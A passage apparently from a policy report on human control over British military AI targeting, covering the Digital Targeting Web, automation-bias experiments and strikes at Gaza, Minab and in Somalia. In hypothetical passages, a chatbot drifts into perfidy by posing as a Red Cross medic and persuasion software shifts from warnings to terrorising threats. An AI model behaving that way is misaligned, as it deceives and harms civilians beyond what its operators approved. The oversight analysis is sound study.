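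In the opposite case, a commander settles almost everything beforehand but nobody approves the individual strike, as with the munition confined to a small patch of desert. The munition counts as an autonomous weapon under the formal test, even though a person exercised most of the judgement.

Software also filters out possible targets before anyone sees them. Suppose sensors detect a column of 400 vehicles and the software shows an officer ten of them. The officer may study all ten carefully and reject three, but nobody has looked at the other 390. One of those might be a bus whose presence would have told the officer that the column was carrying refugees. Under the functional test, human judgement is therefore a matter of degree, whereas the formal test gives a yes or no.

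Whether a system is labelled decision support or a weapon matters because governments have focused mostly on weapons. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) points out that decision support has received comparatively little scrutiny. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies across the targeting cycle, partly to establish where existing policies apply. In February 2026, Luke Pollard extended Britain's requirement for human involvement to targeting software, so a project team cannot avoid the requirement by calling its product decision support, though it still has to work out what the requirement means.

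### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web will test this boundary on a large scale. The Ministry of Defence announced it in May 2025, and a month later the Strategic Defence Review described it as connecting "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". According to POST, sensors detect threats, deciders analyse the information and choose a response, and effectors carry it out.

The web is a collection of linked systems, and each service is contributing its own. The army has Project ASGARD, the navy has the Maritime Fighting Web, and the air force has NEXUS, which passes information directly between aircraft and ground units. These systems will depend on the Digital Backbone, a separate programme for shared networks, data and computing, and that programme is behind schedule.

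*Building the Digital Targeting Web*, from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes prototypes for each part. On the sensor side, software creates surveillance tasks and assigns them as targets appear or as drones and other sensors become free. Under "deciders", Dstl lists a project in which human staff worked with many AI agents, so a "decider" is not necessarily a person. In one of POST's examples, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are approaching an island base and order a jet to shoot them down, but a company that read only Dstl's page could reasonably conclude that software might make some of those decisions.

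The government promised a basic working version of the Digital Targeting Web in 2026 and delivery of the web in 2027, and has announced £1 billion for the work. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025) reported that the teams in charge would have no dedicated funding until 2027. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the results but has limited authority to compel the army, navy and air force. The National Armaments Director Group handles the technical side.

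The same commentary criticised the web for having no defined end state. Officials had told industry that they wanted to increase "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030", and Tollast and colleagues found that later briefing slides expressed a goal in the form "XX targets in XX time". Scale and pace are much easier to count than the judgement behind each target, so a programme that reports its progress in numbers may neglect that judgement.

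RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found that by 3 November 2026 the programme had strong foundations but gaps in its implementation. The paper urged the ministry to publish its reference architecture, the common plan for how the parts fit together, and to test the connections at a realistic scale. Without a published plan, outsiders cannot tell which steps require a person to act.

Project ASGARD shows what the web could mean for soldiers. The Defence Secretary announced it in October 2024, the ministry awarded contracts in January 2025, and soldiers tried a prototype in Estonia four months later, during NATO's Exercise Hedgehog. According to DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, the first major component lets soldiers make battlefield decisions in minutes rather than hours. It uses AI and new communications equipment to help them find and destroy targets.

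In July 2025 the ministry invited companies to develop more AI software for the army's targeting decisions. The tender notice, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, focused on "the 'Decide' element of the target acquisition cycle". The ministry later awarded contracts to 26 companies. Computer Weekly quotes Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, as saying that faster targeting decisions significantly erode human oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians.

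Whether Cole is right about oversight depends on how staff used to spend those hours. Suppose a strike took two hours to arrange, with 100 minutes spent waiting for data and passing it between headquarters, and 20 minutes spent considering the target. Software could eliminate the 100 minutes without shortening the 20. But if the whole process now takes five minutes, staff have also lost at least three-quarters of their time for considering the target. DE&S gives only the overall change from hours to minutes, so its figures don't show how much of that time was lost.

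### "In the loop" and "by exception"

The UK Ministry of Defence's Challenge Book for the web requires that humans "remain in the loop" when AI supports the targeting cycle. This is hard to combine with a guiding principle for the whole programme, "Assume automation; prove trust", which tells companies to design for "machine-speed operations". Companies are also to write policy into the software as code, make its outputs explainable and keep records that nobody can alter.

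A person cannot approve a step at machine speed, so either the principle does not extend to the decision to attack, or being "in the loop" means something less than approving the attack. The Challenge Book does not specify which, but its scenarios suggest the first reading, since in one of them decision-makers authorise courses of action.

The ministry's targeting staff used stronger language at an industry day in March 2026. Tollast and colleagues quote two strategic principles from the slides: "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

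The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which published disclosures about the programme on 13 November 2026, words the first principle differently. Tollast and colleagues cite the slides themselves, so their version is safer to use. Their version uses "automation" rather than "autonomy", but the principle's effect depends less on that word than on which steps are automated by default. "Automation" may sound reassuring because older British doctrine treated automated machines as simpler and more predictable, but simple machines can attack too, as the ship's gun does.

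If the default covers every step, the principle means the opposite of keeping a person in the loop, because the machine proceeds unless an exception requires human attention. Someone also has to define what counts as an exception. If the software refers only low-confidence cases, it controls when a person looks, and nobody reviews its high-confidence mistakes. For example, a classifier that identified a farm lorry as a rocket launcher with 99 per cent confidence would not refer the case to anyone.

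Tollast and colleagues direct most of their criticism at the second principle, which they say "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They compare expecting safeguards to speed up targeting with expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps, so they take time even when software performs them. The paper received funding from defence and technology companies, including Thales and Leonardo, so its criticism does not reflect hostility to the technology. Tollast and colleagues also interviewed practitioners who doubted that such rigorous safeguards were necessary, often because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them.

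The ministry has a better case than these slogans suggest, because automating data handling is different from automating an attack. Only one of the Challenge Book's six challenges is mainly about decisions. The others cover finding and sharing data, combining it, working with poor connections, updating software and training people. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that people should judge particular uses of AI instead of AI in general, and it discusses intelligence processing, target recommendations and autonomous weapons separately. A program that converts an ally's radar data into a British format does not carry out an attack. Having a soldier retype the coordinates by hand would take longer and might introduce a wrong digit, but it would add no judgement. "Automation by default" is sensible for work like this, and it could give staff more time to think about the targets.

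The second principle also has a reasonable reading. Tollast and colleagues are right that a check takes longer than no check, but an automated search of the no-strike list might take a second where a manual search took half an hour. Engineers who record their evidence from the start may also avoid a long review later. The Challenge Book describes a similar approach to software updates, in which automated reviews would show duty holders the new risks without "long and process driven assurance".

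The words "not constrain it" are harder to defend, because IHL sometimes requires attackers to stop a strike, and a safeguard that can never slow an operation cannot stop one. The drafters could have written that safeguards should cause no unnecessary delay, if that was all they meant.

Officials described the programme more modestly in interviews. A senior policymaker told Tollast and colleagues that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Policy staff said they wanted more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". The ministry's published policy takes precedence over an industry-day slide, so the requirement for human involvement still stands.

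But companies design products around what their customer asks for, and those at the industry day saw the slides. Tollast and colleagues think it is too early to be sure that existing policy is sufficient when nobody has set out centrally how the finished process will work. They also found that practitioners had no shared understanding of how their own roles would change.

The ministry could reconcile the instructions by stating that every step up to the recommendation should be automated by default, but that a person must approve the attack. Neither the Challenge Book nor the principles that Tollast and colleagues quote include this statement.

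### One tank, four arrangements

In POST's example of the suspected tank, a radar detects the vehicle, a drone confirms what it is and software picks the gun. Much depends on the details, because the same equipment could work in at least four ways. The times and distances below are invented.

In the first arrangement, people approve every step. A radar operator decides that the signal deserves a closer look and sends the drone. An analyst watches the video and concludes that the vehicle is an enemy tank. A staff officer compares the available weapons, and a commander approves the strike. The software is decision support on both tests, but the process is slow. If each of the four people takes two minutes, a tank moving at 30 km an hour will travel 4 km before the commander approves the strike.

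In the second arrangement, the commander is asked for approval only once. Software sends the drone, recognises the tank and recommends a gun, which cannot fire unless the commander approves. Before deciding, the commander has two minutes to study the live video, a map of nearby buildings and two alternative weapons. This too is decision support on both tests, provided the commander can recognise a tank in the video and may refuse. The commander may also have information the software lacks, such as that a British patrol is due on that road.

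In the third case, the rule is the same, but the screen now shows a tank symbol, the figure "94 per cent" and the name of the gun, and the commander has less time because the next recommendation arrives in ten seconds. Under the formal test, this is still decision support because a person presses the button. But the commander cannot see what the drone saw and can judge the machine's answer only by the machine's own score. A decoy with the right shape and a metal reflector might fool both the radar and the drone. Even a commander with no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could add almost nothing to the decision, so under the functional test the software has chosen the target.

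In the fourth arrangement, nobody approves the strike. The software sends the coordinates to an automated gun, which fires. By the formal test, the whole system is an autonomous weapon, although none of the radar, the drone, the software and the gun would be one on its own.

Applying the functional test to the fourth arrangement requires knowing what limits the commander set. If the commander switched the system on along the whole front, nobody has made any judgement about this tank or its surroundings. If the commander restricted it to one valley for an hour, after checking that the villagers had left and no friendly tanks were nearby, the commander has already supplied most of the judgement the strike needs.

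The table shows the results of both tests and the likely answer under UK policy, which is inferred from the wording of the 2022 and 2024 texts.

| Arrangement | Formal test | Functional test | Fully autonomous under UK policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve every step | Decision support | Decision support | No |
| One informed approval | Decision support | Decision support | No |
| One hurried approval | Decision support | Software chooses the target | Probably not |
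| No approval, whole front | Autonomous weapon | Software chooses the target | Unclear |
| No approval, one empty valley for an hour | Autonomous weapon | Commander supplies most of the judgement | Probably not |

"Human by exception" could produce an arrangement between the third and the fourth, in which the gun fires after 15 seconds unless the commander stops it. A commander who does nothing has not decided to attack, so under the formal test this is a supervised autonomous weapon. Yet a commander who watches live video and can stop the gun may exercise more judgement than one who has to approve a target shown as a symbol.

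A veto is still less safe than a requirement for approval, because if the commander is distracted or the link fails, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a system with a veto fires. This is a strong reason to keep the formal test as a minimum, even though it does not catch hurried approvals.

### How a system can cross the line

A force can move from the second arrangement to the third without changing its software or its rules. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If an officer spent two minutes on each, that would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 officers on eight-hour shifts. With one officer on duty around the clock, each target would get less than 30 seconds. Not every target leads to a strike, but someone has to consider them all to decide which should. Whether the system is decision support in the functional sense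 therefore depends partly on how many people the force assigns to it.

Poor communications can also weaken an approval that looks well informed. The Challenge Book calls for systems that store surveillance data when a connection fails and automatically forward the backlog to headquarters and "relevant effectors" when it returns. During a ten-minute break, the tank could travel five kilometres. The commander might then watch clear video of the tank and approve a strike on a place it has already left, with no reason to hesitate unless the screen shows how old the footage is.

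Another requirement is to pass British targeting data "direct to allied effector based on prioritisation". If the nearest gun belongs to an ally, the British staff may think they are sharing information about a suspected tank, while the allied crew assumes the British have already approved the target. Both sides would have people in the loop, but none of them would have decided to attack the vehicle. To prevent this, the British staff have to state in the message whether anyone has approved the target, who did so and what they approved.

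An inspector can apply the formal test by examining the software, but the functional test requires records of how people used it. The Challenge Book already asks how to keep an auditable record of the "digital decision chain". A useful record would include what the screen showed, how long the officer had to decide, and how often officers refused a recommendation or chose a different weapon. If trials had found that the software was wrong about one target in 20, and an officer then approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, about 50 of those approvals would probably have been mistakes.

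## Does human approval of AI recommendations amount to control?

Human approval amounts to control only if the person approving can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it in time. An officer who approves every recommendation authorises every strike but prevents no errors. Experiments suggest that people are much better at catching bad recommendations when they have their own evidence to compare with the machine's answer. Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret, because armed forces seldom disclose which strikes involved AI or what the approving officer saw.

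As well as showing automation bias, people sometimes reject good advice because a machine gave it, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the opposite failure in the Patriot air-defence system. In 2003 its faulty tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents, one involving an RAF Tornado, that killed three people in total. The crews' reliance on automatic settings made the errors easier to miss. Simply telling officers to distrust the machine would therefore replace one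 kind of error with another.

### What the experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn ran their survey experiment in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 in the UK, and asked them to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, a "team member", described as either a human analyst or an AI, then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The participant could keep their first answer or change it.

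People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

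Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though, since the recommendation might be right. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who trusts AI too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The main comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

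These percentages are low partly because the trials seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those rounds. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

Even the 8.3 per cent figure understates the share of wrong recommendations that cadets would accept, because some cadets had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to change their answer. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well against the clock, a wrong recommendation would match the cadet's own error 23 per cent of the time and mislead the cadet another 8 per cent, so cadets would accept about three in ten wrong recommendations. This is a rough estimate, and the practice rounds had no time limit, but it matters more to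 people near a target than the 8.3 per cent figure does.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI, because they appear to include participants who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answer.

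Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got much worse results from people who had nothing to check the AI's advice against. They asked 135 people in person and 423 online to play a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

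When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In the first, their accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent after these disagreements. They changed their answers even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. They were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests they took the exercise seriously.

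Holbrook and colleagues tested students and members of the public, and did not try to reproduce real military procedure. Their task differed from the West Point task in many ways, so the gap in results may have several causes. One difference that matters for the design of targeting software is that the West Point cadets could look at the aircraft and a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who sees a tank symbol and a percentage has even less information than Holbrook's participants had.

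Unlike both of those tasks, judging proportionality often has no right answer. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice can also shift judgements of value. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot adviser or a human one. Each cadet then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

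Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the robot and human advisers had almost the same influence. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment does not show how many would have changed their answer if simply asked again. Still, it suggests a risk that tests of recognition miss. Software might influence an officer's view of acceptable civilian harm by presenting an attack in terms of total lives saved, even if all its facts are correct.

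### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. A targeting screen will often show the recommendation first, so the officer never forms a separate view. The experiments therefore tested a more careful procedure than many officers may use.

The recommendations were also wrong far more often than those of any system an army would knowingly buy. This matters because people find rare errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a civilian study, notes in its workshop instructions that organisations use an AI only if it is very good at its task, which leaves its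 overseers with few errors to find. A cadet who stays alert during a 12-minute survey might not stay alert in the third week of a campaign, after 2,000 good recommendations.

A targeting cell, however, contains several people, including intelligence staff and a legal adviser, and its members know the consequences of a mistake. None of these experiments tested a full team or serving British officers. They show that approval can fail even when people know the machine is fallible, but they cannot be used to estimate the error rate in a British headquarters.

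### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinian men as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that a check of a sample had found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time, yet officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking that the target was male, before authorising a strike. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, draws on this reporting when it describes officers who approved outputs in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

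If that account is right, what officers checked was a bigger weakness than how little time they spent. About 100 of every 1,000 people Lavender marked would not have been militants. An officer who looked only for a man's voice or name would have caught the few women among those 100 and approved all the men, even with ten minutes for each check.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, that it used no AI system to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim that reviews took only seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted.

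Their version still leaves a problem of control. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence makes a real decision, but it covers thousands of people the commander knows nothing about. Records of the analysts' work could show whether anyone then considered each person, but Israel has not published them.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The strike involved the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff find and choose targets. Bloomberg investigated the strike, relying on officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon review.

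The first failure was in the data. *Bloomberg Learned of US Errors Before the Strike on a School in Iran* (Shafirko, 2026), an article for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, reports that Bloomberg's sources said in June that the United States had recorded the site as a military installation. According to the sources, an intelligence analyst noticed several years before the war that the site had changed and entered this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to choose targets, so the information never reached commanders.

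Kalinin's *A Failure of Intelligence and Technology* (2026), an article for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reports that in September Bloomberg added outdated satellite images and Maven to the list of causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If Maven relied on the old record, the software may have worked as its engineers intended. Better image recognition would not have helped if the image was older than the school.

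People made the decisions that let the error through. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigators also pointed to staff cuts, a weakened office for protecting civilians and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline blames AI more than his own list of causes supports. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His opinion fits the other evidence, because someone could have approved the strike in good faith on the basis of a false record.

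EconoTimes reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in the strike and found grounds to believe that it was a war crime. Bloomberg, which put the number of children killed at 123 or more, mainly traced how the school came to be on a target list. Neither account establishes how much Maven contributed, and until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders cannot tell whether the school would have been hit without Maven.

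Haste at the moment of approval does not explain the Minab strike very well. The school was at a fixed location, so planners could have checked it months earlier. Tollast and colleagues attribute the pace of the opening strikes to decades of accumulated data, but such data can also contain old mistakes. An officer given another ten minutes with the same record and image would probably still have approved the strike, but a recent photograph or the analyst's note could have stopped it.

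### Maven in Somalia

The US military began using an early version of Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, compared American strikes there in the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results. Airwars counted 64 alleged strikes before Maven arrived and 153 after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

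Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in the average to 0.52 deaths per strike, which a few very deadly strikes could explain.

The Intercept published the study under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. This is true, but readers could assume from it that AI caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm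 from each one, even without AI.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers anyone who presents greater precision as an established fact. But the comparison cannot rule out a modest benefit, because the looser rules might have hidden it. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months.

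The necessary records may not exist. Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official had said at the time that AI had helped with the targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When the reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. A military that cannot tell when it used AI cannot show that its software saves civilians or find out which kinds of recommendation its officers should have refused.

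One strike in Syria shows how people and software can both contribute to a mistake. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not released the results of a second review.

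If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal error was concluding that its occupants were a threat, and Shabibi's account suggests that a person made that error. Software can flag something without indicating what it means, and a commander in the middle of a raid may treat the alert as a warning.

### The arithmetic of tempo

The estimate of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour in the previous section is second-hand, and it describes what small teams might be able to do, not what a real headquarters has done. It is still useful for working out how much time extra approvers would add.

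| Approvers on duty | Time per decision if one person approves | Time per decision if two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 seconds | Not possible |
| 20 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 200 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

These times assume that nobody takes a break, waits for a video to load or asks a colleague a question.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which found that 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. If both groups handled 1,000 decisions an hour, the older cell would have had about two hours of staff time for each decision and the newer one 72 seconds. Much of the older cell's work was probably data handling, but some of its staff could also have noticed if something looked wrong.

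Averages can also make the position look worse than it is, because some decisions are easy. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommendations can each be properly refused in ten seconds. Twenty approvers have 72,000 seconds of working time an hour between them. The refusals would take 9,000 of those seconds, leaving ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100 recommendations. A fast process can therefore include slow decisions, provided that staff are quick only when they refuse. A hasty refusal may let an enemy escape, which can also lead to deaths, but it does not cause a strike on civilians.

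Human approval works as control only if most recommendations are easy to refuse. But with good software, nearly every recommendation would look plausible, including the few bad ones. The better the software is at screening out obvious mistakes, the more time people need to find those that remain.

### Making approval count

Independent evidence is the best-supported remedy. In the experiments, people resisted wrong advice far better when they could check it, and at Minab the information that contradicted the target record already existed in another system. But it is easy to overestimate how independent two checks are. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but if both rely on the same old database, an error in it gets past both every time. Staff need to know where a second source's information came from before counting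 it as a separate check.

Designers could also make officers think before they see the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation first, or an AI that gives advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own study, participants answered first and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed, so answering first offers little protection when people have no grounds for confidence in their answer.

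A forced delay has the same limitation. A compulsory 30 seconds on each of 1,000 decisions would take between eight and nine hours in total. That time is worth spending if the officer has live video to watch, but it is wasted if the screen shows only a symbol and a score.

Training may help, and the West Point results are the best evidence for it. Cadets there learn about AI throughout their degree, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Kahn and colleagues caution that they cannot prove training was the reason. The cadets were also better at the task, answered three years later than the civilians, and had chosen a military career. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a one-day course could make officers trust the software more without teaching them where it fails.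 Practising on examples the software gets wrong would probably be more useful than general lessons about AI.

Displays of uncertainty influence people. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. The researchers regard this as good calibration, because the cadets matched their trust to the stated reliability. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets behaved sensibly given what they knew, but the label could still mislead them about how far to trust the advice.

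A confidence score is therefore only as reliable as the testing behind it, and it may not measure what an officer needs to know. Software could assign 99 per cent confidence to its identification of a building in a satellite image and have no information about who uses the building now. For a fixed target, an officer would learn more from the date of the newest image and the date when someone last confirmed the building's purpose than from a percentage.

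A limit on targets per approver would at least protect the time that other remedies need. A maximum of 20 an hour would allow three minutes per decision, and 1,000 decisions in an hour would need 50 approvers. Commanders would be tempted to suspend the limit during a major attack, when they want more targets and have fewer people to spare. None of the experiments described here tested such a limit, so any particular number is currently a guess. The right number also depends on the target, since a tank alone in a desert may need less than a minute and a building in a town may need a day.

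Automated second checks avoid the shortage of people because they can run on every target. A separate program could compare each location with no-strike lists, recent maps and registers of schools and hospitals, and hold the strike until a person resolved any conflict. At Minab, a program that searched the analyst's tool might have found the note about the change of use. One that searched only the official database would have confirmed the mistake. A second check can also weaken the first, because officers may treat "no conflict found" as proof that a target is military when it means only that no list mentions the place. And if the program raises 200 alarms and 190 are false, staff may soon dismiss them all.

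Armed forces could measure the combined effect of these remedies by planting errors in an exercise. Staff would mix 50 recommendations they know are wrong with several hundred good ones and count how many of the wrong ones the approvers stop. Repeating the test at different speeds would show how tempo affects the result. If a team stopped 45 of the 50 at 20 targets an hour but only 15 at 200 an hour, its commanders would know that the team would approve most bad recommendations at the higher speed.

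## Does human control extend to influence, cyber and electronic operations?

Much of what British forces want from AI does not involve a strike that an officer would approve. The UK's exclusion concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so it usually does not cover software that sends persuasive messages, jams a radio network or breaks into a computer. People are still supposed to control such software, but the rules requiring this are looser and come from several sources.

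### The rules that apply

The ethical principles for AI that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022 cover every military use of AI, "from battlespace to back office". They therefore apply to a program that writes leaflets as well as one that aims a gun. Staff must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action, and define how people will control it. The ministry calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential", but lets the level of control vary with the context. JSP 936 adds what the ministry calls "more detailed policy directives".

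Luke Pollard extended the human-involvement requirement to targeting software. Because British targeting policy covers non-lethal as well as lethal operations, the requirement may also apply to software that chooses an audience to persuade or a network to jam. This is an inference from the wording, and it does not settle how much human involvement a message needs.

Some cyber tools might fall within the exclusion. A program that searched a network for power generators and burned out each one it found would have selected and attacked targets in any ordinary sense, and the 2022 annex does not limit its main commitments to lethal weapons. But the annex does not define a weapon, so officials could argue about whether code is one.

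### When does an operation count as an attack?

The IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply mainly to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds the UK, defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers generally judge violence by its results, so hacking a dam so that it floods a valley is an attack. The British government similarly said in 2021 that a cyber operation can be an attack if its effects resemble those of a physical attack.

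A leaflet or an hour of radio jamming does not normally reach that threshold. Operations that disable something without breaking it are harder to classify. Suppose malware shuts down a power company's computers for three days, until engineers restore them from backups. The ICRC would treat this as an attack. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, would require physical damage, or at least a loss of function that takes new parts to repair. The proportionality rule applies if the ICRC is right, but on the narrower view it may not apply unless the blackout would foreseeably injure people, for example by cutting power to a hospital.

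Below the threshold, the Protocol still requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. This duty gives commanders a much less specific standard for judging an operation than the proportionality rule does.

### Threats, ruses and perfidy

The Protocol also forbids acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A text message that tells residents to leave because forces will attack a nearby arms depot is a warning, which the law often requires. A message that threatens to bomb their homes, sent mainly to terrify them, is unlawful even if no bomb follows. Software rewarded for making people flee might shift from warnings towards threats, because frightening people is an effective way to make them leave.

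The law of armed conflict allows forces to deceive an enemy with ruses, including camouflage, decoys and false information. For example, they may forge an order that sends an enemy company down the wrong road. The law prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting them to trust in a legal protection, with the intention of betraying that trust. It would be perfidy to forge an offer of a truce to collect the wounded and then strike those who turn up.

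Language models make this line easier to cross by accident. An operator might approve a chatbot that poses as an enemy supply clerk and asks soldiers where they are. If soldiers answer more readily when the chatbot claims to be a Red Cross medic, it might switch to that claim. The conversation would barely change, but a strike based on the answers could then be perfidious. Misusing the Red Cross name or emblem can be unlawful even if nobody dies.

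IHL applies only in armed conflict, but in peacetime international law still forbids one state from coercing another over matters that the other may decide freely. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection funded by the National Cyber Force, includes a contribution from an official of that force who signs as DW. DW considers operations that would distort nearly everything a foreign leader sees, accepts that they might count as unlawful coercion under the UK's current reading of the law, and suggests that Britain rethink where it draws the line.

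### British influence and cyber units

The army set up 77th Brigade in 2015. It was to have up to 2,000 people, including specialists in psychological and media operations, according to The Conversation's *Army joins the social media war with psy-ops brigade*. Its annual operating costs, including military pay, rose from £7.6 million in 2015–16 to £14.5 million in 2023–24, according to freedom of information figures published by the UK Defence Journal. Al Pinkerton, an MP who had visited the brigade, told the Commons that it was tackling Russian disinformation in eastern Europe, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK expanding cyber capabilities amid US pause*.

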